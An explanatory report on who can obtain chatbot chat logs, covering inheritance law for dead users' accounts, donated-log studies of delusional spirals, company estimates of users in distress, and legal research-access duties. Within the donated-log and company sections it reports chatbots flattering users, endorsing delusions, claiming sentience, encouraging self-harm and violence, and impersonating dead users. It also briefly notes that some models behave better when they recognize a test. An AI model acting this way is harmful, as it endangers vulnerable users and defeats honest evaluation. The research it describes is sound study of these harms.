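If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a family needs someone who can consent for the dead user. The leading case is *Ajemian v. Yahoo*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 2017. John Ajemian died in 2006 without a will. His brother and sister, as his personal representatives, asked Yahoo for the contents of his email account, and Yahoo replied that the Act prohibited it from providing them.

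The court held that a personal representative can give the "lawful consent" the Act requires, even if the user never consented. Otherwise nobody could consent for a person who died without leaving instructions, and the court found no clear sign that Congress meant to interfere with the states' long-standing control over estates.

This was only a partial victory for the family. The Act allows a company to disclose emails with consent but doesn't require it to, and Yahoo also argued that its terms of service let it deny access to the account. The court sent the question of whether they did back to a lower court, so eleven years after the accident the siblings still had no right to read the emails.

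The decision binds only Massachusetts courts and concerns email, so a family elsewhere can cite it but not rely on it. It also helps less in states with the Uniform Act, where a company can still ask for proof that the user consented.

In 2012, a federal court in California refused to enforce a subpoena to Facebook from the family of Sahar Daftary, who had died in a fall in Manchester, England. The family wanted evidence from her account about her state of mind. The judge noted that Facebook could still choose to provide the material.

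Yahoo and Facebook had little stake in what their users' messages contained, but a chatbot company's product wrote half of the log, and that half may be the main evidence against the company. Letting the company decide what to disclose is therefore much harder to defend than it was for email.

### Germany, the rest of the EU and the United Kingdom

In Germany, by contrast, a user's account passes to their heirs by default. In 2012 a 15-year-old girl died after a train hit her in a Berlin underground station, and her parents wanted to know whether she had killed herself. Her mother had the password to her Facebook account, but Facebook had turned the account into a memorial page and blocked logins. In July 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for the parents. It held that the girl's contract with Facebook passed to her heirs like any other contract, and that heirs have the same right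 to read digital messages as letters and diaries.

Facebook then gave the parents a USB stick holding a PDF of more than 14,000 pages. In 2020 the same court ruled that this wasn't enough and that Facebook had to let them move around the account as their daughter could, but without posting from it.

The same reasoning should apply to ChatGPT, since its users also have a contract with the company. But the right belongs to the heirs, who may not be the closest relatives. If a man leaves everything to his partner, she inherits his log and his parents have no claim to it.

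GDPR played little part in the parents' victory because it doesn't protect the data of people who have died. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) points out that privacy laws elsewhere, including California's, don't protect it either. Each EU country can make its own rules for such data. France lets people leave instructions about their data after death, and Italy lets relatives exercise a dead person's data rights for family reasons that deserve protection. In 2021 a court in Milan used the Italian rule to order Apple to help the parents of a young man killed in a car crash get into his iCloud account.

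The United Kingdom has no comparable right. After a child's death, a parent can ask the company, and the Online Safety Act regulates how some companies must handle the request. Ofcom's *Supporting bereaved parents to get the answers they need from online services* (2025) describes draft guidance on these duties, which was open for comment until March 23, 2026. Ofcom expects companies to:

- explain in their terms how parents can make a request and what evidence they need
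- reply in good time
- offer support, perhaps through a helpline
- run a simple complaints process with a named team or person in charge

Ofcom developed the draft after interviewing bereaved parents, who described significant barriers to getting answers. The duties concern openness and courtesy, so a company could meet them all and still refuse to release chats to a parent. They also apply only to some of the services that the Act regulates, which probably excludes many chatbots.

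The coroner is usually a better route, and can get a dead child's data from regulated services through Ofcom. Parents are "interested persons" at an inquest, and a coroner must normally give them relevant documents on request, so they may be able to read parts of a log that the company would not have sent them. This also works for an adult's death if the coroner obtains the log another way, such as from the person's phone.

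Relatives may also be able to obtain chat logs without the chatbot company's cooperation if the dead person gave a clinic a copy. In the United States, a personal representative can generally request a dead patient's medical record under HIPAA. In England and Wales, the Access to Health Records Act 1990 lets the representative, or someone with a claim arising from the death, apply for the relevant parts of the record.

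### Legacy contacts

A legacy contact is a person the user has chosen to receive an account's data after the user's death. As of December 2026, no major chatbot company appears to offer a legacy contact feature designed for chat logs, though Google's general tool may cover some logs.

| Tool | What the user sets up | What the chosen person receives | Chatbot logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Inactive Account Manager | Up to ten people, and a waiting period of 3 to 18 months without activity | The kinds of data the user selected, with three months to download them | Probably Gemini chats, if the user selects activity data |
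| Apple, Legacy Contact | One or more people, who each need an access key and a death certificate | Photos, messages, notes, files and backups for three years, but no saved passwords | Copies the user had saved, such as screenshots or an export |
| OpenAI, Trusted Contact | One adult | An alert while the user is alive | None |

The waiting period a user sets in Google's tool affects how many Gemini chats a relative can obtain. In 2025, Gemini deleted chats after 18 months by default. If the waiting period is also 18 months, the user's last chats will reach their deletion date at about the time Google contacts the relative. A three-month wait would leave roughly 15 months of chats. Google also accepts requests from relatives of people who never set up the tool, but it decides case by case and may require a court order.

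Apple's tool requires proof of death, so it can't release data just because someone has stopped using their phone. It doesn't give access to logs on OpenAI's servers, and it leaves out saved passwords, so the contact can't use it to sign in to ChatGPT. A user who wants her husband to have certain conversations could export them and save the file in iCloud.

Van Kempen and colleagues reviewed the policies of popular chatbot companies and found that the policies mainly cover what happens to the account when a user dies, if they address death at all. They also asked two chatbots about a dead user's data. ChatGPT referred requests for deletion or transfer to the company and refused to disclose personal data or impersonate the dead person. Replika disclosed sensitive personal and financial information and agreed to impersonate the deceased. This was a small preliminary test, and a chatbot's description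 of its company's procedures is poor evidence of what the staff would do.

OpenAI could add a legacy setting fairly easily, since it already lets adults nominate and confirm a contact. Users could choose whether that person receives none of their chats, the last month or everything. Under the Uniform Act, this choice would override both the will and the terms of service, and it would count as the user's consent if the Stored Communications Act applies. OpenAI would also not have to guess what the user wanted. Until such a setting exists, a user can name the account, the reader and the dates in a will or a signed note. For example, the note could let a sister read the last six months of ChatGPT conversations and nobody read the rest.

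### Privacy after death

People have good reasons to want some secrets kept after they die. A man may have told a chatbot about an affair, a debt or his doubts about his faith because he was sure his wife would never know. If she reads the chats after his death, they can't embarrass him, but they could change how she remembers their marriage. Living users may also confide less if they expect relatives to read their chats one day. Medical privacy rules already reflect this argument. HIPAA protects a patient's information for 50 years after death, and British doctors' duty of confidentiality also continues after a patient dies.

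Chatbot logs are only partly comparable to the diaries and letters of the dead. The usual argument for giving families access is that they have always read such papers, and the German court treated a Facebook account the same way. But someone who keeps a diary in a drawer knows that relatives will find it one day and can burn it, while a chatbot user may assume that a password will keep the logs private. A diary also rarely contains years of idle questions about symptoms, money and sex.

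A log can also reveal private information about people other than the user. If a woman told ChatGPT about her sister's abortion, their father could learn about it from the log. The German court gave little weight to the privacy of the girl's Facebook friends, because people who send a message can't control who eventually reads it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot log, because the sister sent nothing and probably has no idea that the conversation exists.

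Logs can also serve purposes that neither the user nor the family would have accepted. Van Kempen and colleagues describe a growing interest in "griefbots", which imitate a dead person using data the person left behind, and cite a Character.AI chatbot that impersonated a murdered young woman without consent. A long log would be excellent material for building one. The case of Ms. A, the patient in San Francisco who came to believe her dead brother had left a digital version of himself, shows how badly a griefbot could affect someone who is grieving and unwell.

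Relatives can still have strong reasons to read a log. Parents may want to know whether they missed something, whether a younger child is in danger from the same person or app, and whether they have a legal claim. The public can benefit too. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Laura Reiley, Sophie Rottenberg's mother, has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to dead users' conversations. Reiley could describe what ChatGPT wrote to her daughter only because the family found the chats.

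The Tumbler Ridge order shows that a dead user's privacy may carry little weight in court. CP24 reports that Corley allowed only narrow redactions, chiefly of advice on making explosives and other weapons, and set release for December 8. She refused to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the case. She also noted that in more than a month no person or public body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. Only OpenAI had argued for secrecy, and it was defending itself against claims based on the same chats. Few would object to the result, because the shooter killed eight people, but a company protecting itself could also be the only party defending the privacy of a user who harmed nobody.

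Relatives don't always need the whole log. The last few weeks, together with any earlier conversations about death, self-harm or medication, would answer most questions about why someone died, and would usually leave out private matters such as an affair or a sister's abortion. For an adult who left no instructions, releasing only those passages to the personal representative seems a better default than releasing everything or nothing, and a court could order more. Parents of a child who died should start with a stronger claim, unless the log or the circumstances suggest that the child was afraid of one of them. Someone other than the company and the family would have to choose the passages, since each has reasons to prefer some over others.

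## What donated logs have shown researchers

Researchers need many logs to see whether the same things happen to different people, and the most direct way to get them is to ask users. In data donation, users export their own data and give it to researchers. Dash and colleagues studied the memory entries of ordinary ChatGPT users this way. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and analyzed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. They believe their paper, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, is the first in-depth study of such cases.

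### How a donation works

The team, based mainly at Stanford University, went through these steps:

1. A university ethics committee, which weighs the risks to participants, approved the study.
2. The researchers sought volunteers from September 2025 to January 2026 through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. Journalists also referred people whose stories they had investigated. Stanford's SPIRALS website still invites people to describe a harmful experience and, if they wish, add transcripts.
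3. Volunteers consented and filled in an online survey. They could skip any question, and only four of the 19 gave their age and gender.
4. They uploaded their logs. Eight of the 19 logs were PDF or Word files, which did not show message times or the model used.
5. Software replaced names, email addresses and phone numbers with invented ones.
6. The researchers labelled the messages according to what each one contained, which social scientists call coding.
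7. The team stored the logs. It has published its definitions and labelling software but will not release the logs in full.

Some donors came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Etienne Brisson launched it in Quebec in March 2025, while a member of his family was in hospital after a breakdown (Patriquin, 2025, *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*). With the donors' consent, the group removed identifying details before the researchers saw the logs. The group can reach people who would not answer a university's advertisement. But Brisson calls its members "the victims of AI", and many of them probably already blame the chatbot when they donate their logs.

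The researchers left out non-English logs, files that were hard to process, such as images, and logs that showed no sign of delusions. The 19 remaining logs range from 125 messages to 121,415, which is almost a third of the total. Moore and colleagues calculated each percentage separately for every user and averaged the results so that the heaviest user didn't dominate.

### How reliable the labels are

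Five of the researchers read samples of the logs, listed what they saw, and revised the list over several rounds into 28 codes, each with a written definition and examples. One code covers messages in which the chatbot implies it is sentient, and another covers messages in which the user shows delusional thinking. There were 391,562 messages, too many to code by hand, so the researchers used a Google language model to apply the codes, giving it each message together with the three before it.

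To check the model, the team took 20 messages for each code, 560 in all. The model had flagged half of them, and the rest were chosen at random. Three researchers labelled each message without seeing the model's answer, and the majority label counted as correct.

| | Researchers: code applies | Researchers: code does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model: code applies | 183 | 116 |
| Model: code does not apply | 8 | 253 |

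The model and the researchers agreed on 436 messages, or 77.9 percent. This percentage overstates how well they agreed, because even random labels would sometimes match. The kappa statistic corrects for this and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

The model applied a code to 53.4 percent of the messages and the researchers to 34.1 percent. If their choices had been unrelated, both would have said yes to about 18.2 percent of messages (0.534 × 0.341) and no to about 30.7 percent, so they would have agreed on 48.9 percent by luck. Kappa divides the agreement beyond luck by the most that was possible:

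(0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The published kappa for agreement between the model and the researchers is 0.566. The researchers' agreement with one another was 0.613, on a version of kappa for more than two people. By convention, these values count as moderate to substantial agreement. The model did nearly as well as a human reader would have, but the researchers themselves often disagreed about what counts as, for example, giving the user "grand significance".

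Most of the model's mistakes were false positives. The researchers rejected 116 of the 299 messages it flagged, while it missed only 8 of the 191 to which they applied a code. In the random half of the sample, the model applied a code 49 times and the researchers 25 times. Many of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high.

### What the logs contained

The findings are more reliable for some codes than for others. Each kappa in this table is based on only 20 messages, so it is a rough estimate.

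| What the message does | Average share | Kappa, model against researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 0.50 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 0.24 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 0.49 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 0.89 |
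| User treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% of user messages | 0.70 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages | 0.40 |

The best-supported result is that the chatbots presented themselves as having feelings or consciousness in all but one of the logs. Every user also treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. The 15.5 percent figure for delusional thinking has much weaker support. In the test, the researchers agreed with the model on eight of the 12 messages it had marked as delusional, and they found two more that it had missed.

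About half the logs involved invented science, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was conscious. The delusions often began in ordinary ways. One user who was writing a screenplay had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love with it. Another doubted the chatbot's claims to be conscious and showed it articles and the opinions of people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger.

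When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a romantic message from either side, conversations also lasted more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same relative point. Affection from a chatbot may keep people talking, but people who have settled in for a long conversation may also become more affectionate.

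#### Suicide and violence

Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. They did not search the rest of the logs by hand, so people who hinted at suicide without naming it may be missing.

After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2 percent of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4 percent. In 9.9 percent, about seven cases, it encouraged or assisted self-harm. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of cases and encouraged it in 33.3 percent. The paper gives the figure for encouragement as 17 percent in one place.

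These last figures are uncertain because the researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the model to label the replies. In the test on 560 messages, they agreed with only three of the ten replies that the model had flagged as assisting violence, and three of ten for self-harm. Also, only two of the 19 users wrote five or more violent messages. The share of replies that encouraged violence may therefore be well below a third.

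Individual replies can still be alarming. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, and said that if he still wanted to "burn them" afterwards, he should do it with her beside him. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

### What 19 logs cannot show

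The study has no comparison group, so a chatbot that praises the user in 65 percent of its messages to deluded people may praise everyone that often. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that many of their codes also fit harmless conversations and can't distinguish delusional logs from others. To learn what is distinctive about the delusional logs, researchers could apply the same codes to logs from people who used the same model just as heavily and came to no harm.

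The donors were also self-selected. They had to believe that a chatbot had harmed them, still have the log, and be willing to let strangers read it. People who remain convinced by their delusions are unlikely to volunteer for a study of harm, and those who deleted their chats out of shame have no logs to donate. Because the researchers excluded logs without delusions, they can't estimate how often people who report harm from a chatbot are deluded.

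Researchers also can't work out from these logs how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many users the 19 represent. Hospital records are better for this, since researchers can count everyone treated, as Bergson and colleagues did at Vanderbilt. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 24 of the 28 patients whose psychosis the Vanderbilt team linked with chatbot use came to the hospital after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Four-fifths of the messages whose model Moore and colleagues could identify came from conversations with GPT-4o. These findings fit the view that GPT-4o was unusually flattering, but it was also very widely used at a time when chatbot use was growing fast.

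The logs don't show what caused the delusions either. Moore and colleagues had no medical records for most of their donors, so they couldn't tell who was already ill, had stopped sleeping or was taking drugs. They could see that a delusion grew during a conversation but not whether it would have grown without one.

### Written accounts compared with transcripts

In September 2026, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues at King's College London published *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, an analysis of 185 reports that people had sent to the Human Line Project through a form on its website. The study used no logs. Users wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Two raters with clinical experience read each report, and a third person settled disagreements.

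They judged that delusions were present in 102 reports, or 55 percent. More than half of all reports described social isolation, a third described the breakdown of a relationship, and about a sixth described losing a job. Four relatives or friends reported a suicide. Eight reports mentioned recovery.

The contents of a report depend on who writes it and which questions are on the form. Descriptions of lost insight, meaning that the person could no longer recognize their beliefs as doubtful, were 38 percentage points more common in reports by other people than in users' own. This is expected, since people who lack insight rarely notice. Fifty-five percent of users mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9 percent of the reports by others. The form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the overall figure of 32 percent is probably too low. The same form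 had a question about what type of harm the chatbot had caused, which encourages people to blame the chatbot.

Written reports also leave gaps about what the chatbot said. The raters found that it validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 reports with delusions. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the model flagged at least five messages from every user's chatbot as endorsing a delusion. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the logs and from the model's tendency to flag too many messages. But a mother who writes that her son "thought the computer was God" may never have seen its replies, so her silence about them is not evidence that the chatbot disagreed with him.

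Transcripts also show patterns that went unnoticed at the time. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF psychiatrists who documented Ms. A's case, describes a colleague's patient who worries about her health and asks ChatGPT the same question about an ache 20 times a day. Each answer is sensible and reassuring, but the repetition may make her anxiety worse. She might report that ChatGPT calmed her down, although her log would show her asking again half an hour later.

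Personal accounts are better than logs at showing what happened away from the screen, such as a hospital admission or the end of a marriage. The best evidence combines accounts and logs. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed people about their experiences, including many of the 19 donors, and Moore and colleagues report that these accounts matched the logs. The King's College reports and some of the Stanford logs came through the same support group, so a few people may appear in both studies, which makes their similar findings less independent than they look.

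Morrin also leads a project at South London and Maudsley, a mental health service, that will search anonymized patient records for mentions of chatbots. Like the Danish and Vanderbilt searches, it will cover a known number of patients but won't include their chatbot conversations.

### The UCSF study that links logs to treatment records

A UCSF study could supply some of what these projects lack. UCSF (2026) announced in January that its psychiatrists would work with Stanford scientists to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. UCSF Magazine reported in its fall 2026 issue that Sarma's team was inviting patients at the university's psychiatric clinics to send in their logs. This appears to be the same study, although the magazine doesn't mention Stanford. No results appear to have been reported by early December 2026.

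Treatment records would give the researchers dates and diagnoses that do not depend on the donor's memory. If a man entered hospital with mania on June 12, the researchers could check whether he had begun sending more messages, or sending them later at night, in the weeks before. They could also look for the same change in patients with depression and in those whose illness stayed stable. If messaging increased only after symptoms appeared in the record, heavy use would look more like a symptom, as with Sarma's patient who takes many showers when manic.

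Even a clear pattern would not prove that the chatbot caused the illness, because a sleepless week can lead to both mania and heavy chatbot use. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure. The study also can't answer this question for people who never become patients.

Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis. Companies could use them to restrict access to a chatbot or alert a child's parents. Markers that work among psychiatric patients would produce a larger share of false alarms among all users, because crises are rarer in that larger group.

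### Donors who are unwell, bereaved or in danger

#### Consent during or after an episode

Someone in an acute episode may want to donate their logs because of the illness. Two of the 19 users felt a need to report their discoveries to authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. A user in that state could see a Stanford survey as a chance to win recognition for what he believes is a great theory, and might lack the capacity to decide whether to donate his whole log.

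Researchers can reduce this problem by accepting the file, leaving it unread for a month or so, and then asking again for the donor's consent. Donors should be able to withdraw, and the consent form should say when that stops being possible, for example once the team has published its totals. The form should also name any outside systems that will process the log. Moore and colleagues removed identifiers and then sent messages to a Google model, and a donor who had lost trust in one AI company might not expect another's software to handle the text. They also disclose research support from OpenAI and Google, which donors would probably want to know before sharing ChatGPT logs.

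In the UCSF design, the donors are patients of the institution that studies them, so a patient may think that refusing will annoy her psychiatrist. Someone outside her care team should invite her to donate her logs, and her psychiatrist should not learn whether she agreed unless she wants that.

#### Logs of people who have died

Moore and colleagues received logs from relatives as well as users. US federal research rules define a human subject as a living person, so they do not require consent on behalf of someone who has died, though an ethics committee or university can ask for more. The rules can still protect living people described in a log. GDPR also does not cover the dead.

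Researchers have to decide whose permission is enough to use a dead person's log. A widow who finds her husband's log on the family computer can upload it, but his adult children may object, and he may have told the chatbot things he hid from her. Researchers should ask for the agreement of the personal representative, if there is one, and for any sign of what the dead person wanted. They should also accept part of a log, such as the final two months for a study of suicide.

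A grieving donor may also want to know why the person died. A study of patterns across many logs can't answer that, and the researchers should say so before the donor uploads anything. If the family is suing the company, a lawyer should see the log before they donate it, because a copy held by a university could become evidence.

#### Other people in the log

A log usually describes people who never agreed to the research, such as a violent former partner or a colleague with a drinking problem. Replacing names helps, but a reader who knows the town may still recognize "my brother-in-law, the fire chief". Some of the 19 donors had already appeared in prominent news stories, so anyone who remembers the coverage may be able to match a short published summary to a name.

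Researchers can't practically ask permission from everyone a user has mentioned. But they can avoid studying those people, and paraphrase passages about them instead of quoting. A later section describes methods for removing identifying details and the limits of those methods.

#### Signs of current danger

A donated log can show that someone is at risk now. Suppose a woman uploads her log on November 3, and it includes a message from November 1 in which she planned an overdose. If the team reads it in January, it will be far too late to help. If the Human Line Project has already removed her details, which protects her from exposure, the researchers won't know whom to call. The King's College team received no contact information.

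In their ethics statement, Moore and colleagues describe approval, de-identification and staff training, but no procedure for donors in danger. A workable procedure would start on the upload page, which should say plainly that nobody monitors the logs for emergencies, give crisis numbers and ask whether the donor is safe today. The intermediary that removes identifying details could keep a sealed list linking each log to a contact address.

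The team could also run an automated check on the day a log arrives. Across all 19 logs, the model flagged 214 messages for suicidal or violent thoughts, which a clinician could read in an afternoon. The check would miss some people and flag others whose crisis passed a year ago, so the clinician should contact the donor before contacting anyone else. The consent form should explain what the researchers must report, such as the abuse of a child, because a donor can't take back a disclosure once the authorities have it.

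### Calls for a larger collection

The Center for Humane Technology, a US advocacy group, wants far more data of this kind. It points out that the public knows how Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT developed only because his family found them and sued, and it argues that research shouldn't depend on lawsuits. The group advised the family's lawyers, but its point still holds.

The paper's case against the substitutes for these logs is also fairly strong. WildChat, a large public collection of donated chats, consists mostly of conversations with obsolete models, and the origins of the chats are hard to trace. Many safety tests use an AI to play the user, but nobody can tell how realistic those conversations are without real ones to compare them with. Some models can also recognize a test and behave better during it.

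The group wants researchers to be able to follow an anonymous user across many sessions and to link the transcripts to information such as age, health or loneliness. It suggests borrowing from medicine, where UK Biobank lets approved researchers study data from half a million volunteers. The US drug regulator's Sentinel System leaves health data with the hospitals and insurers that hold it, and researchers receive only answers to their questions.

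The Sentinel approach would protect donors best, but it would not be enough on its own for chat logs. A researcher who could only ask how many messages contained delusions would get the model's count and could not check how many labels were wrong. Moore and colleagues found their model's errors by reading the messages. A collection could let most researchers send questions and a few read small samples under supervision.

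Collecting more logs will not by itself fix the bias in who donates, as the Center for Humane Technology accepts. Only about one in 20 people invited to join UK Biobank did so, and its volunteers are healthier than the general population. A collection of chat logs could have donors who are less healthy than the general population if it recruited mainly through support groups. It should therefore also recruit ordinary users, who would supply the comparison group that the 19 logs lack. Teenagers would be hard to include because researchers normally need a parent's permission, and the parent would learn that the log exists when asked.

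Linking donated logs to health information would make the collection more useful, but each added detail would make it easier for a thief or a hostile lawyer to identify a donor. The Character.AI sale showed that an archive can remain after the promises a company made when gathering it no longer apply. An independent custodian should hold donated logs for a fixed period, under terms that forbid their sale and still apply if the custodian closes. In the United States, a federal Certificate of Confidentiality can protect identifiable research data against demands in court.

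Researchers can collect donated logs without the companies' permission, but donors can give only what a company's export includes, so the group's claim that data donation can "ignore the companies entirely" is only partly true. OpenAI's export, for instance, doesn't appear to include its safety flags. The people least likely to donate may also be the ones researchers most need to understand, and only the companies hold their logs.

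## How researchers get logs from companies

Chatbot companies can count cases across all their users rather than only among volunteers. A company can analyze its logs itself and publish totals, or share some logs with researchers it chooses. A law can also require the company to give researchers access, which leaves it the least control.

### Company estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the most widely quoted figures on worrying conversations. The company wrote detailed definitions of these conversations, had outside mental health experts review the definitions, and estimated what share of ChatGPT's traffic met them.

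| Sign in the conversation | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide row represents more than a million people a week, and the psychosis row roughly half as many. Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would overstate the total. The two suicide percentages measure different things, because only the second includes implicit signs. The weekly shares also don't give a yearly total. If the same people write about suicide every week, the yearly number is little more than a million, but if most of them are new each week, it is many times larger. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published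 newer estimates by early December 2026.

The size of the error is unknown. OpenAI says it has to balance precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are worrying, against recall, the share of worrying conversations that its system finds. It gives a figure for neither. Together they determine the true number:

true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

Suppose the system flags 0.07 percent of users. The true share would be about 0.02 percent if precision were 25 percent and recall 75 percent, but 0.14 percent, six times as high, if precision were 80 percent and recall 40 percent. These precision and recall figures are invented, and OpenAI may already have corrected for such errors, but it doesn't say so.

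OpenAI also estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies about psychosis, mania and similar problems by 65 percent in real traffic, compared with the August version. It doesn't give the starting rate, so failures may have fallen from 20 percent to 7 percent or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader scored the new version at 92 percent and the old one at 27 percent. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, so the remaining 8 percent is not a real-world failure rate.

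Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, though some of that agreement would occur by chance.

Outsiders can send ChatGPT troubling messages and ask clinicians to grade the replies, but they can't check the 0.07 percent figure without the logs, the full definitions and the system that applied them. OpenAI could let others test the figure without releasing any logs by publishing the system's precision and recall and letting independent clinicians read a random sample of conversations on its premises. Totals by age group would also help, since the rate among 15-year-olds may be very different from the combined rate for adults and teenagers.

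### How Clio summarizes chats without showing them to staff

Anthropic described a system called Clio in December 2024. It lets staff study what people use Claude for without reading their conversations:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and notes a few facts, such as its topic and language.
2. Software groups conversations that have similar topics.
3. The model writes a title and a short summary for each group, with instructions to leave out personal details.
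4. The system drops groups that contain too few people or conversations, and a model checks the rest for private information.
5. The model sorts the groups into broader categories for analysts to browse.

An analyst using Clio might see how many conversations concerned "coping with a breakup" but not what anyone wrote. Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations with known topics and reported that it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. That figure is weak evidence of how well the method would find people who are ill, because recognizing a delusion is harder than recognizing a topic.

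In June 2025 Anthropic used Clio to estimate that 2.9 percent of Claude conversations were emotional, such as requests for advice, coaching or companionship. In January 2026 it published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, also designed to protect privacy. It looked for replies that could badly distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory, and found severe cases in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.08 percent). The similarity to OpenAI's figure of 0.07 percent for psychosis and mania is a coincidence, because Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot might mislead someone, while OpenAI counted users who showed symptoms.

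Clio's privacy protections limit what it can reveal about harm. It drops small groups of conversations, which removes unusual cases, possibly including ones like that of Ms. A, who thought ChatGPT had found her dead brother. Clio also analyzes each conversation separately, but a crisis may build over weeks of conversations. Other researchers can run the published method on chats they already hold, but not on Claude's logs, and they can't see which groups Clio dropped.

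Users may object even to this, since software still processes their most private conversations without anyone asking them first. Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for enforcing its rules, in which authorized staff can trace a suspicious group of conversations back to accounts. How private the method is therefore depends on how the company sets it up, and users have to trust the company about that.

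### Sharing by choice and the case of Crisis Text Line

Companies sometimes work with universities without handing over logs. In a joint project published in March 2025, OpenAI kept control of the logs and ran automated software over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to look for emotional content, while the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 volunteers.

Crisis Text Line is a US charity whose trained volunteers reply to texts from people in distress, so its records look much like chatbot logs. From the mid-2010s, it let approved academic researchers study de-identified conversations. Applicants needed a worthwhile question and approval from an ethics committee. A 2019 article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* presented the program as a model for other organizations. Texters could have their data removed by sending the word "loofah".

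Crisis Text Line also used the conversations commercially. In 2018 the charity set up a company, Loris.ai, to sell software that helps customer service staff handle difficult conversations, and shared de-identified data with it. The charity owned part of Loris and stood to receive some of its revenue, and for a time Nancy Lublin ran both. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. Within days the charity stopped sharing data with Loris and asked the company to delete what it had.

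The charity argued that the data identified nobody, that its terms of service disclosed the sharing, and that income from Loris could support a free service. The dispute was about consent and money rather than a leak. Someone who texts a helpline because she wants to die is unlikely to read the terms first, and few texters would have guessed that their messages might help a company deal with annoyed customers. A technology researcher on the charity's board, danah boyd, had supported the arrangement and later said publicly that she had been wrong.

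Accepting a chatbot's terms at sign-up is poor evidence that a user agreed to research, and no evidence that she agreed to a commercial spin-off. A company could ask about research in a separate question, at a calm moment, and rule out commercial use. However, asking brings back the self-selection that affects donated logs. An independent ethics committee could reasonably let researchers study de-identified logs without individual consent if the research question is important enough and users can opt out, but it should never allow logs to be used without consent to develop a product.

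Whoever decides on access should also have no stake in the decision. Crisis Text Line had a conflict of interest because its data could earn money. A chatbot company has the same conflict, and a study may also show that its product harmed people. It can choose sympathetic researchers, offer only harmless data, or withdraw when the results are unwelcome. Social media companies have already cut back researchers' access. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) mentions X's high charges for data, Meta's closure of its CrowdTangle tool, and gaps and bugs in TikTok's research service. A voluntary scheme would be more credible if an outside panel chose the projects and a contract guaranteed researchers access for a fixed period and the right to publish without the company's approval.

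### The legal duty in Article 40

The EU's Digital Services Act removes most of that choice for the largest services. Article 40 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give non-public data to "vetted researchers", whom a national regulator has approved to study systemic risks in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list harm to minors and "serious negative consequences to personal physical and mental well-being" among those risks. A study of chatbots and self-harm easily fits these categories.

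On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the European Commission has designated a very large online search engine, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with the designation, so as of early December no researcher has been able to use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to get ChatGPT logs. OpenAI must also assess the service's risks every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026).

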